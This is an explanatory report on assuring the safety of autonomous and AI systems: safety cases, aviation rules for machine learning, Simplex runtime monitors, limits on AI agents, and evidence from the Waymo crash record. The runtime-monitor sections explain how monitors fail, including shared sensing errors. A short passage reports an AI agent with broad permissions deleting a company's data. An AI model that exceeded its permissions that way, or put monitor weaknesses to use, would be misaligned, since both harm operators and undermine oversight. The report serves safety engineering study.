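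The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020, and the third edition, from 2023, added material on heavy trucks. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case must address the many hazards and common oversights that the standard lists. UL 4600 sets no pass mark or maximum crash rate. This suits new technology, for which nobody knows the right test yet, but it makes the result depend heavily on how good the argument is and who checks it.

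The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) gives more detailed instructions for the learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of a safety case. For example, the forklift's makers would translate "brake for any person in the path within 7 metres" into a requirement for the network, such as detecting at least 999 of every 1,000 people at that distance, in every posture and level of lighting that occurs in the aisle. The team would then collect separate images for training and for final tests.

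The two ISO documents are for road vehicles, so forklift makers can borrow their methods but do not have to follow them. The standard for their machines, ISO 3691-4, dates from 2020 and was revised in 2023. Its test of whether a truck can detect people uses two cylinders, an upright one about as thick as a leg and a thicker one lying on the floor. Neither resembles a worker leaning out at chest height, so a forklift could pass the test and still hit a worker in that position.

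### What regulators accepted in 2026

Aviation regulators have set some of the clearest limits on learned software. They assign each piece of equipment an assurance level based on the worst effect an error could have, from A for a crash to D for a minor effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept machine learning only below level B.

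EASA is writing general rules before it approves many products. It proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third version of its technical guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA also warns that just having a human "in the loop" is not enough. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

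The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. Its *Technical Discipline* states that assuring the safety of machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". For one early project, the FAA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace agreed on what evidence would show that a small neural network met the rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, and a pilot decides whether to use it. Collins chose a level D function so that both sides could work out the method with little risk to anyone.

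A joint committee of the standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE is writing ED-324, a standard that both regulators might accept. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA is also concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers work and does not adequately cover how the finished network performs.

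A network that detects pedestrians for a driverless car would probably belong at level A or B, since an error could kill someone. Road vehicles therefore already use machine learning for the kind of task that aviation's standards committee does not yet know how to approve, and people who expect driverless cars to have gone through the same checks as airliners are mistaken. This does not show that the cars are unsafe, since a car, unlike an aircraft, can stop at the roadside, and its makers can gather evidence from millions of miles of driving.

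Other industries have built on the methods they already used:

- **Rail:** The European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case for signalling equipment. Learned software matters mainly for trains on open lines, where a camera may have to spot a person or a fallen tree.
- **Shipping:** The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships sets goals instead of detailed designs. It calls for a risk assessment and a description of the conditions in which the ship can operate.
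- **Nuclear power:** British, Canadian and American regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024. They advise operators to start from existing safety engineering and to consider both how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be.

### A small safety case

Safety cases became established in Britain's nuclear industry. They spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Developers of driverless vehicles now use them too. Aurora said it had completed one for its route between Dallas and Houston before it removed the drivers from its trucks in 2025. It has published the framework of claims, but outsiders would need the evidence behind them to judge whether the argument is sound.

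For the forklift, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to carry pallets in this aisle, at up to 2 metres per second, while people are working there. The makers would support this claim with smaller ones, each with an argument and evidence. The figures here are invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We have found the important hazards | Two different methods of analysis give consistent results | Records of both analyses and accident reports from similar warehouses |
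| The forklift can stop in time | It needs 3 metres to stop and reacts to people at 7 metres | 500 stopping tests with a full load, on dry and wet floors |
| The protective electronics rarely fail | The scanner, wiring and brakes together meet SIL 2 | Certificates and failure-rate calculations |
| The camera detects people the scanner misses | The network finds nearly everyone in pictures of the aisle | It detected 19,990 of 20,000 people in test images |

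The network's overall score of 99.95% is accurate, but it does not support the last claim. Suppose a reviewer sorts the images by posture and finds that only 40 of the 20,000 people were leaning out from a shelf, and that all 10 people the network missed were among those 40. The network's score is then 75% for people leaning out, whom the scanner cannot detect.

The team could have found the gap by checking the evidence against its own hazard analysis, which listed the leaning worker as a reason the forklift might not brake. To fill the gap, the makers could collect thousands of images of leaning workers and train the network again. They could also add a second scanner at chest height, or put mesh across the shelves and have workers pick from the other side. The mesh would be the most dependable solution because it removes the dangerous situation, and the makers would no longer have to prove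 that the network recognises leaning workers.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Leveson objects to the way many companies use safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Hazard analysis works against this bias because the analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer who had to find out how the forklift could kill someone would look closely at the 10 people it missed, even though its score of 99.95% might satisfy an engineer defending it.

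In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aerospace company BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but about 40% of the hazards in it were still marked "open" and another 30% were "unclassified". In the official review, published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

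One reply to Leveson is to have independent reviewers check the safety case. This helps only if they have the time, expertise and access to examine the evidence themselves, and can refuse to approve the case. A reviewer whose bonus does not depend on the forklift's launch has less reason to overlook the 40 leaning workers. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for approving work it had not properly checked.

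Another reply is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the method. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) proposes listing the reasons each claim might be false and trying to rule them out. Confidence in a claim depends on how many of these doubts the team has eliminated. For the forklift's camera, one doubt would be that the test images contain too few leaning workers. The team would have to resolve it or leave it visible in the case. This answers much of Leveson's objection, since it gives the team the same task as hazard analysts. The team could still list only doubts it already knows how to dismiss, so the method works best when outsiders can add to the list.

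Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who know the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the answer is already known. His criticism and Leveson's apply most strongly when a company writes the case at the end of a project to justify a decision it has already made, and less when engineers begin it early and use it to decide what to test and change.

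Companies can also test a safety case after the system enters service. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim in the case is false. The forklift's owner could use ceiling cameras to count how often the moving forklift comes within a metre of a person. If the case predicts one such event in 10,000 hours and the cameras record three in the first month, something in the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. Similarly, the violations that Austin's school district recorded after Waymo's first software update were evidence that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses.

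These measurements do not depend on how optimistic the people who wrote the safety case were, but they come only after workers have been exposed to the risk. They also protect workers only if someone has the authority to stop the forklift when the results are bad. The makers can reduce this problem by deciding before launch which results would take the forklift out of service. For example, if they have already written in the safety case that two near misses are too many, it is much harder for anyone to dismiss three as bad luck.

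## Limits and fallbacks while the system is running

The forklift's makers may never be able to prove that its neural network recognises every worker. But they can limit the harm when the network fails by adding a simpler part that can overrule it and that they can check thoroughly.

The US Air Force protects pilots in a similar way. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the same approach works when the main controller is a neural network. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path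 with the same calculation whether a person or software is flying.

### A proven controller behind an unproven one

The best-known version of this approach is called Simplex, and it has three parts. The main controller is capable but unproven, like a neural network that drives a car. The backup controller can do much less, perhaps only brake in a straight line, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. A runtime monitor switches between them. On each pass through the control loop:

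1. The main controller proposes a command, such as holding the car's speed at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph).
2. The monitor calculates where the car would be by the next check if it carried out that command.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup controller could still keep the car safe from there.
4. If it could, the car carries out the command. If not, the backup controller takes over.

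The third step matters most, because a car can be doomed before it hits anything. Suppose the car is heading for a wall and the backup controller can slow it by 4 metres per second every second (4 m/s²):

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres

At 40 metres from the wall, the car is undamaged but the backup controller can no longer prevent a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for states from which the backup controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller a little before the car leaves these states, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, and the main controller might accelerate the car at 2 m/s² between checks, it must switch about 53 metres from the wall.

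The backup controller only has to keep the system safe, not do the main controller's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. If a car's backup controller can only brake, engineers need to prove only that it brakes in time, and they do not have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the main controller's neural network. This would be useful for companies like Waymo, whose cars began passing stopped school buses after a software update. A monitor with the fixed rule "stay stopped while the red lights are flashing" could have held the cars in place if it recognised the lights.

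*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which engineers do not have to prove the backup controller safe beforehand, because a monitor checks the controller's plans during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

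Designers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. If they return it as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may repeat its mistake, and a car may lurch between braking and accelerating. Many systems therefore keep the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS waits until the aircraft is no longer on course to hit the ground, while other systems wait for a person to reset them.

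A monitor that intervenes too often can be dangerous as well. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to make Auto GCAS wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to recover. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors need the opposite balance, because reopening for no reason does little harm, while closing on a person could injure them.

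### How far behind should a car stay?

A car's monitor needs an exact rule for when to brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules put five common-sense principles, such as "Right-of-way is given, not taken", into mathematical form. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving technology.

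The simplest principle is not to hit the car in front. RSS assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes at no less than some minimum rate until it stops. The distance it needs is:

safe distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car, t is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

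Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The car behind covers 10 metres during its response time, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. By then it is travelling at 21 m/s and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. At 20 m/s that is a two-second gap, which many driving instructors recommend.

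The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40 metres |
| The car behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 73 metres |
| The car behind can brake as hard as the front car | 13 metres |
| The front car is already stationary | 65 metres |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that brakes whenever the gap is too short will never hit the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than the formula assumes. A company could make this assumption safer by raising the assumed braking limit. But if the limit were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the formula's values because those values determine how much risk a car may take with other people's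 safety.

### When the monitor misses the same thing

The formula needs the distance to the car in front. If the monitor gets that distance from the same neural network as the main controller, and the network fails to detect the car, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to the actual road because the monitor's input is wrong.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dealt with sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent systems to detect each object. How much this helps depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose each misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But if the second system misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the first misses, perhaps because both have trouble with dark clothing at night, both will miss 1 in 10,000,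 which is 100 times as many. A radar and a camera are a better pair because they are likely to fail for different reasons.

False data can also make a monitor cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation system that leads Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. The aircraft therefore checks that incoming data is within a reasonable range, and Auto GCAS will not act if a system it depends on has failed. Not acting is sensible with a pilot in the cockpit, but a driverless car that loses its monitor has nobody to take over, so it should stop driving as soon as it safely can.

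The monitor can also crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and backup controller run correctly on every pass through the control loop. A fault in the operating system could disable both, so putting them on the same computer as the main controller is risky.

Even a monitor with perfect sensors enforces only the rules engineers have given it. RSS would not keep a car out of a closed freeway lane if the lane were empty, because the car would have nothing to hit. Engineers have to think of each rule beforehand, so a monitor is much better at preventing familiar accidents, such as rear-end collisions, than at handling unexpected situations.

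### Limits on what an agent may do

An AI agent that orders stock or books freight can have a monitor too, usually other software that checks the agent's requests against set limits before carrying them out. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner, writing on Mondaq, advise manufacturers to make the agent ask a person before it exceeds limits on an order's value, its quantity or changes of route. They advise this because contracts with AI suppliers typically limit compensation to the fees the customer has paid, and one bad order can cost far more.

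A shop that normally orders 100 units a day might cap orders at 300. This would have blocked the 1,200-unit order caused by duplicated sales records. The cap should apply to the day's total, since an agent could otherwise place four orders for 300. It would also block a large order that the shop needs before a holiday, so someone must be able to raise it.

Caps do not catch mistakes that fall below them. The lawyers describe a hypothetical agent that avoids a traffic bottleneck by sending a temperature-sensitive shipment through extreme heat or cold. A plausibility check could compare the weather forecast along the route with the temperatures the product can withstand. In another example, an agent mistakes a delay in the data for a delayed shipment and pays for air freight, but the original shipment arrives on time. Checking the truck's location first would have prevented this.

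Checks on an AI system need information from a source independent of that system. Gael De Martelaere, who heads procurement at the chemicals manufacturer Hexion, told TechTarget that AI tools increasingly generate the data that other AI tools use. He did not know how companies could then trust the results. If one agent writes the wrong temperature limit into a database and another checks a route against that limit, the check won't catch the error.

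Approval by a person is most useful for actions that are expensive or irreversible. An action's price does not determine whether it can be reversed. A company may be able to cancel a $50,000 order within an hour, but a $200 delivery can ruin a batch of vaccines.

Making some actions impossible is safer still. An agent that only needs to look up addresses should have credentials that let it read the database but not change it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had much broader permissions. Instructing an agent not to delete anything is weaker protection, because engineers can test whether a database blocks deletions, but nobody can prove that a language model will always follow an instruction.

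The medical shipping company Mercury limited the information its AI could use as well as what it could do. Its internal chatbot answers questions from the staff who coordinate shipments. The first version failed because it used outdated files that contradicted newer ones. The company's chief executive, Josh Medow, disconnected it from the company's wider data and rebuilt it with current documents the company had verified. He says this made the chatbot reliable, although he gave no error rates. The coordinators still make the decisions, so someone who knows the business can catch a wrong answer before it affects a shipment.

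### Advice for industrial control systems

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published similar advice for power stations, water works and other critical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment, which it calls "operational technology". Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

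According to the agencies, smaller predictive models already help detect equipment faults, and some run in the controllers themselves, while language models are mostly used in business offices. The agencies conclude in their guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, because they can invent plausible but false information.

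Other AI may control equipment, but the agencies want operators to limit this unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow unnoticed. They also advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. This is close to Simplex, with the existing control system as the backup. For example, a water company could let a model adjust its pumps but return to the old fixed settings if pressure left a set range.

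Returning to manual control works only if staff can still run the plant by hand. The guidance warns that they may lose those skills if they rely on AI, and that false alarms can distract them and lead to further mistakes. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other sources, including their own senses. It also tells operators to update their emergency procedures, because adding AI creates new ways for the plant to fail.

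The advice is voluntary and comes from cybersecurity agencies. Much of it concerns attackers, but limits on an AI system's authority help in the same way whether an attack or an ordinary error causes the wrong command. The weakest part of the advice is its reliance on human oversight, because people often miss errors in automation that usually works, while fixed thresholds for switching the AI off do not depend on anyone's attention.

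### When stopping is not safe

All of these protections need a fallback state, the condition a system enters when it cannot continue safely. For a warehouse forklift, this is usually a controlled stop. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest it could fly in a safe circle, which works until the fuel runs low. A car can stop, but not safely in the middle of a freeway. An agent that orders insulin for a hospital can stop without causing immediate harm, but patients will suffer if nobody notices before the stock runs out.

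Fallbacks also have limited capacity. A fallback that works for one failed flight plan or one car that needs help may not work for hundreds at once, as Britain's air traffic service found in 2023 and Waymo found in 2025.

### The 2023 British air traffic failure

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris shut down the software that processes flight plans for NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. The software had to find the part of the route that crossed British airspace and send the details to controllers.

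*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, explains how the software failed. It found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then looked for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in that plan but referred there to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before it entered.

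Because this was impossible, the main system shut itself down to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup system took over, but NATS's investigation report says it "applied the same logic to the flight plan with the same result". Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own hardware and power supply, which would have helped if a computer had broken, but not when both systems processed the flight plan in the same way. In a Simplex design, the backup is a different and simpler system, so it should not share the main system's faults.

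The remaining fallback was for staff to type in the flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. The software typically handled 800 an hour at busy times. NATS also had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as airlines changed their plans.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down |
| 08:59 | Engineers on site try restarting the software |
| 11:00 | NATS begins restricting flights |
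| 11:47 | A more specialised engineer arrives after a delay in traffic |
| 12:32 | The four hours of stored data run out |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the software's manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells NATS how to isolate the flight plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimated that it cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure. NATS considers the shutdown correct because a controller working from a false route could endanger aircraft. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without causing any delays.

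Stopping the processing of every flight plan because of one is harder to defend. NATS argued that the software could not ignore a difficult plan, since controllers need accurate information about every aircraft. But the software could have set the plan aside for a person to enter by hand while it processed the rest. It also did not identify which plan had caused the error, so the engineers did not know which one to remove. Once they contacted the manufacturer, isolating the plan took 19 minutes.

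NATS also found that its software requirements had included a step that would have handled this case, but the manufacturer had accidentally left it out. The software was conventional, so the failure isn't evidence of how reliable AI is.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

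Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes requests that a remote assistant confirm its interpretation of the situation. So many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, so it could return them to its depots in groups.

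Waymo did not publish the number of stalled cars, the number of remote assistants or the waiting times, but a simple example shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose one remote assistant serves 20 cars and each request takes a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help on average once every two hours, at random times. The assistant is busy for 10 minutes an hour, and a car waits about six seconds on average.

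The assistant can answer only one car a minute, so if all 20 cars ask at once, the last waits 19 minutes before the assistant starts on its request. If each car meets another dark junction after five minutes of driving and asks again, it gets one answer every 20 minutes. It drives for 5 of those minutes and stands still for the other 15.

Some robotaxis were also stuck behind others, according to an observer writing for Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. If the car at the front of a line is last in the queue for help, every car behind it waits 19 minutes, even those that already have an answer. Clearing the jam means helping the front car first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately.

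Hiring more remote assistants would help, but it would be expensive. To cut the longest wait in the example to one minute, the company would need 10 assistants for 20 cars, and they would have almost nothing to do on normal days. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars.

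Fewer checks mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake, so Waymo's solution is safe only if the cars handle dark junctions well by themselves. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo did not report how many involved help from an assistant. An assistant could instead answer once for a whole district, for example by confirming that all its lights are out. This would clear the queue almost immediately, but one wrong answer would affect every car in the district.

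The power cut made roads more congested and may have delayed emergency vehicles, but Waymo's remote assistance kept working. It might fail in a larger disaster. Philip Koopman, the engineer who doubted that developers could fix unusual situations one at a time, said that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut off the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, leaving cars waiting indefinitely for remote assistance. Each car would need to find a place to park by itself, away from junctions and fire stations. A company could test this by disconnecting a large simulated fleet all at once and counting how many cars block the road.

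## How much evidence shows a system is safer than a person

Engineers can analyse hazards and add monitors, but only a record of real driving shows how often a self-driving system still hurts people. That record has to be very long, because deaths are so rare that even a car no safer than a human driver can travel a great distance without killing anyone.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose that every mile a driverless car travels carries the same small chance, p, of a death. The chance that it drives n miles without one is:

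chance of no deaths = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

Statisticians often ask for 95% confidence. Here that means a car as dangerous as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is about 275 million miles (2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109), which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years.

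NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. The safer human drivers become, the more miles a system must drive to show that it is as safe. The benchmark also depends on which deaths are counted. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the same six months, which lowers the requirement to 267 million miles. The council includes deaths on private property and deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts only deaths on public roads within 30 days.

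These are minimum distances. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises from 294 million miles to about 465 million. Even 294 million miles without a death would show only that the car is probably no worse than the average driver. People in one of the surveys by Liu and colleagues wanted the car to be four to five times as safe, and showing that would take 1.2 to 1.5 billion miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 expected deaths, to measure the death rate of a car about as safe as a human driver to within 20%.

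### Why a software update weakens old evidence

The formula assumes that p stays the same for all n miles, but a software update can change it. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after an update in September 2025, and their earlier mileage could not have revealed that fault.

A strict statistician would restart the mileage count with every software release. Waymo had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June, a pace of about 4 million a week. At that pace, it would need about 17 months on unchanged software to reach 294 million miles, but it replaced the release that had the school bus fault after about two months.

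Restarting the count of miles after every update is too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged and Waymo retests each release. Its overall results have also been steady. Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 7.1 million miles, and the company now reports 82% fewer over 271.3 million.

A bad software update can still go unnoticed in an average over a long period. If an update had doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes for a month in the spring of 2026, there would have been about 11 extra crashes, and the reduction over the whole record would have been 81% instead of 82%. Waymo pools data from all its software versions because smaller samples would give less certain results.

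More frequent harms are easier to check after each update. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles on the streets Waymo uses. By the same formula, 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough, and Waymo's fleet covers that in less than four weeks.

### Waymo's published record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. It counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it. It reports crash rates per million miles, using data through the end of June 2026.

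| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count of 3 could also rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report.

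Results for single cities can be even weaker. The company lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, including Kusano and colleagues' comparisons over 7.1 million miles (2024) and 56.7 million miles (2025). Reviewers checked the methods, but Waymo produced the mileage figures and wrote the crash reports. Waymo publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

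### What insurers and outside researchers found

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims for Waymo's self-driving cars with those for human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, the peer-reviewed study found 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a later study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

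Liability claims are a closer measure of fault than crash counts, because people usually claim against the driver they blame. But a company whose cars record every crash on camera can defeat a doubtful claim more easily than an ordinary motorist can, so better evidence may explain some of the difference in claim rates between its cars and human drivers.

The most thorough independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.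 In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but its cars had driven few miles there.

The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. It also reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled the previous year. The crash rate can fall while the number of crashes rises because the company put many more cars on the road. If a fleet drives four times as far and has three times as many crashes, its rate drops by a quarter. The newspaper's trend compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers.

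Other drivers cause many of the crashes that Waymo's cars still have. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, and reports that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

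Jang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all the companies that file federal reports. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. This ratio could make the cars look safer than they are if they brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, although Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving at impact.

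Anyone who relies on the written reports also depends on the companies' wording. Jang used a language model to sort the reports. In 26 crashes, the damage data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched the data in only 7 of them.

Waymo is the only robotaxi company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate, and its record is not evidence about its competitors' safety. Robotaxi companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

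### Which drivers, which roads, which crashes

These studies compare Waymo with the average human driver. That is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but it is too lenient for a careful driver deciding whether to take one. If careful drivers have half as many serious crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% lower than theirs. Under the same assumption for minor injuries, the margin would shrink more, from 82% to 64%.

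Taxi and ride-hail drivers might be a fairer comparison, since they do the same job on the same streets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator. The other source of data on ride-hail crashes was a study of 5.6 million miles by the University of Michigan and partners including General Motors, Cruise's owner. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, the company used that study to judge its own first million driverless miles. A million miles is enough to compare minor crashes, but not serious injuries. Even with no serious injuries, a million miles would rule out only a rate above 3 per million, which is 14 times the human rate on Waymo's streets.

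The choice of human crash data matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. The IIHS figure includes neither adjustment and covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs.

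Comparing Waymo's own crash rate in the city with IIHS's benchmark lowers the reduction from 90% to 47%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's count includes slight injuries that a person might not report. When Teoh and colleagues applied their stricter definition to both sides, they found a reduction of 76%. Waymo's cars do better in every comparison, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 82%.

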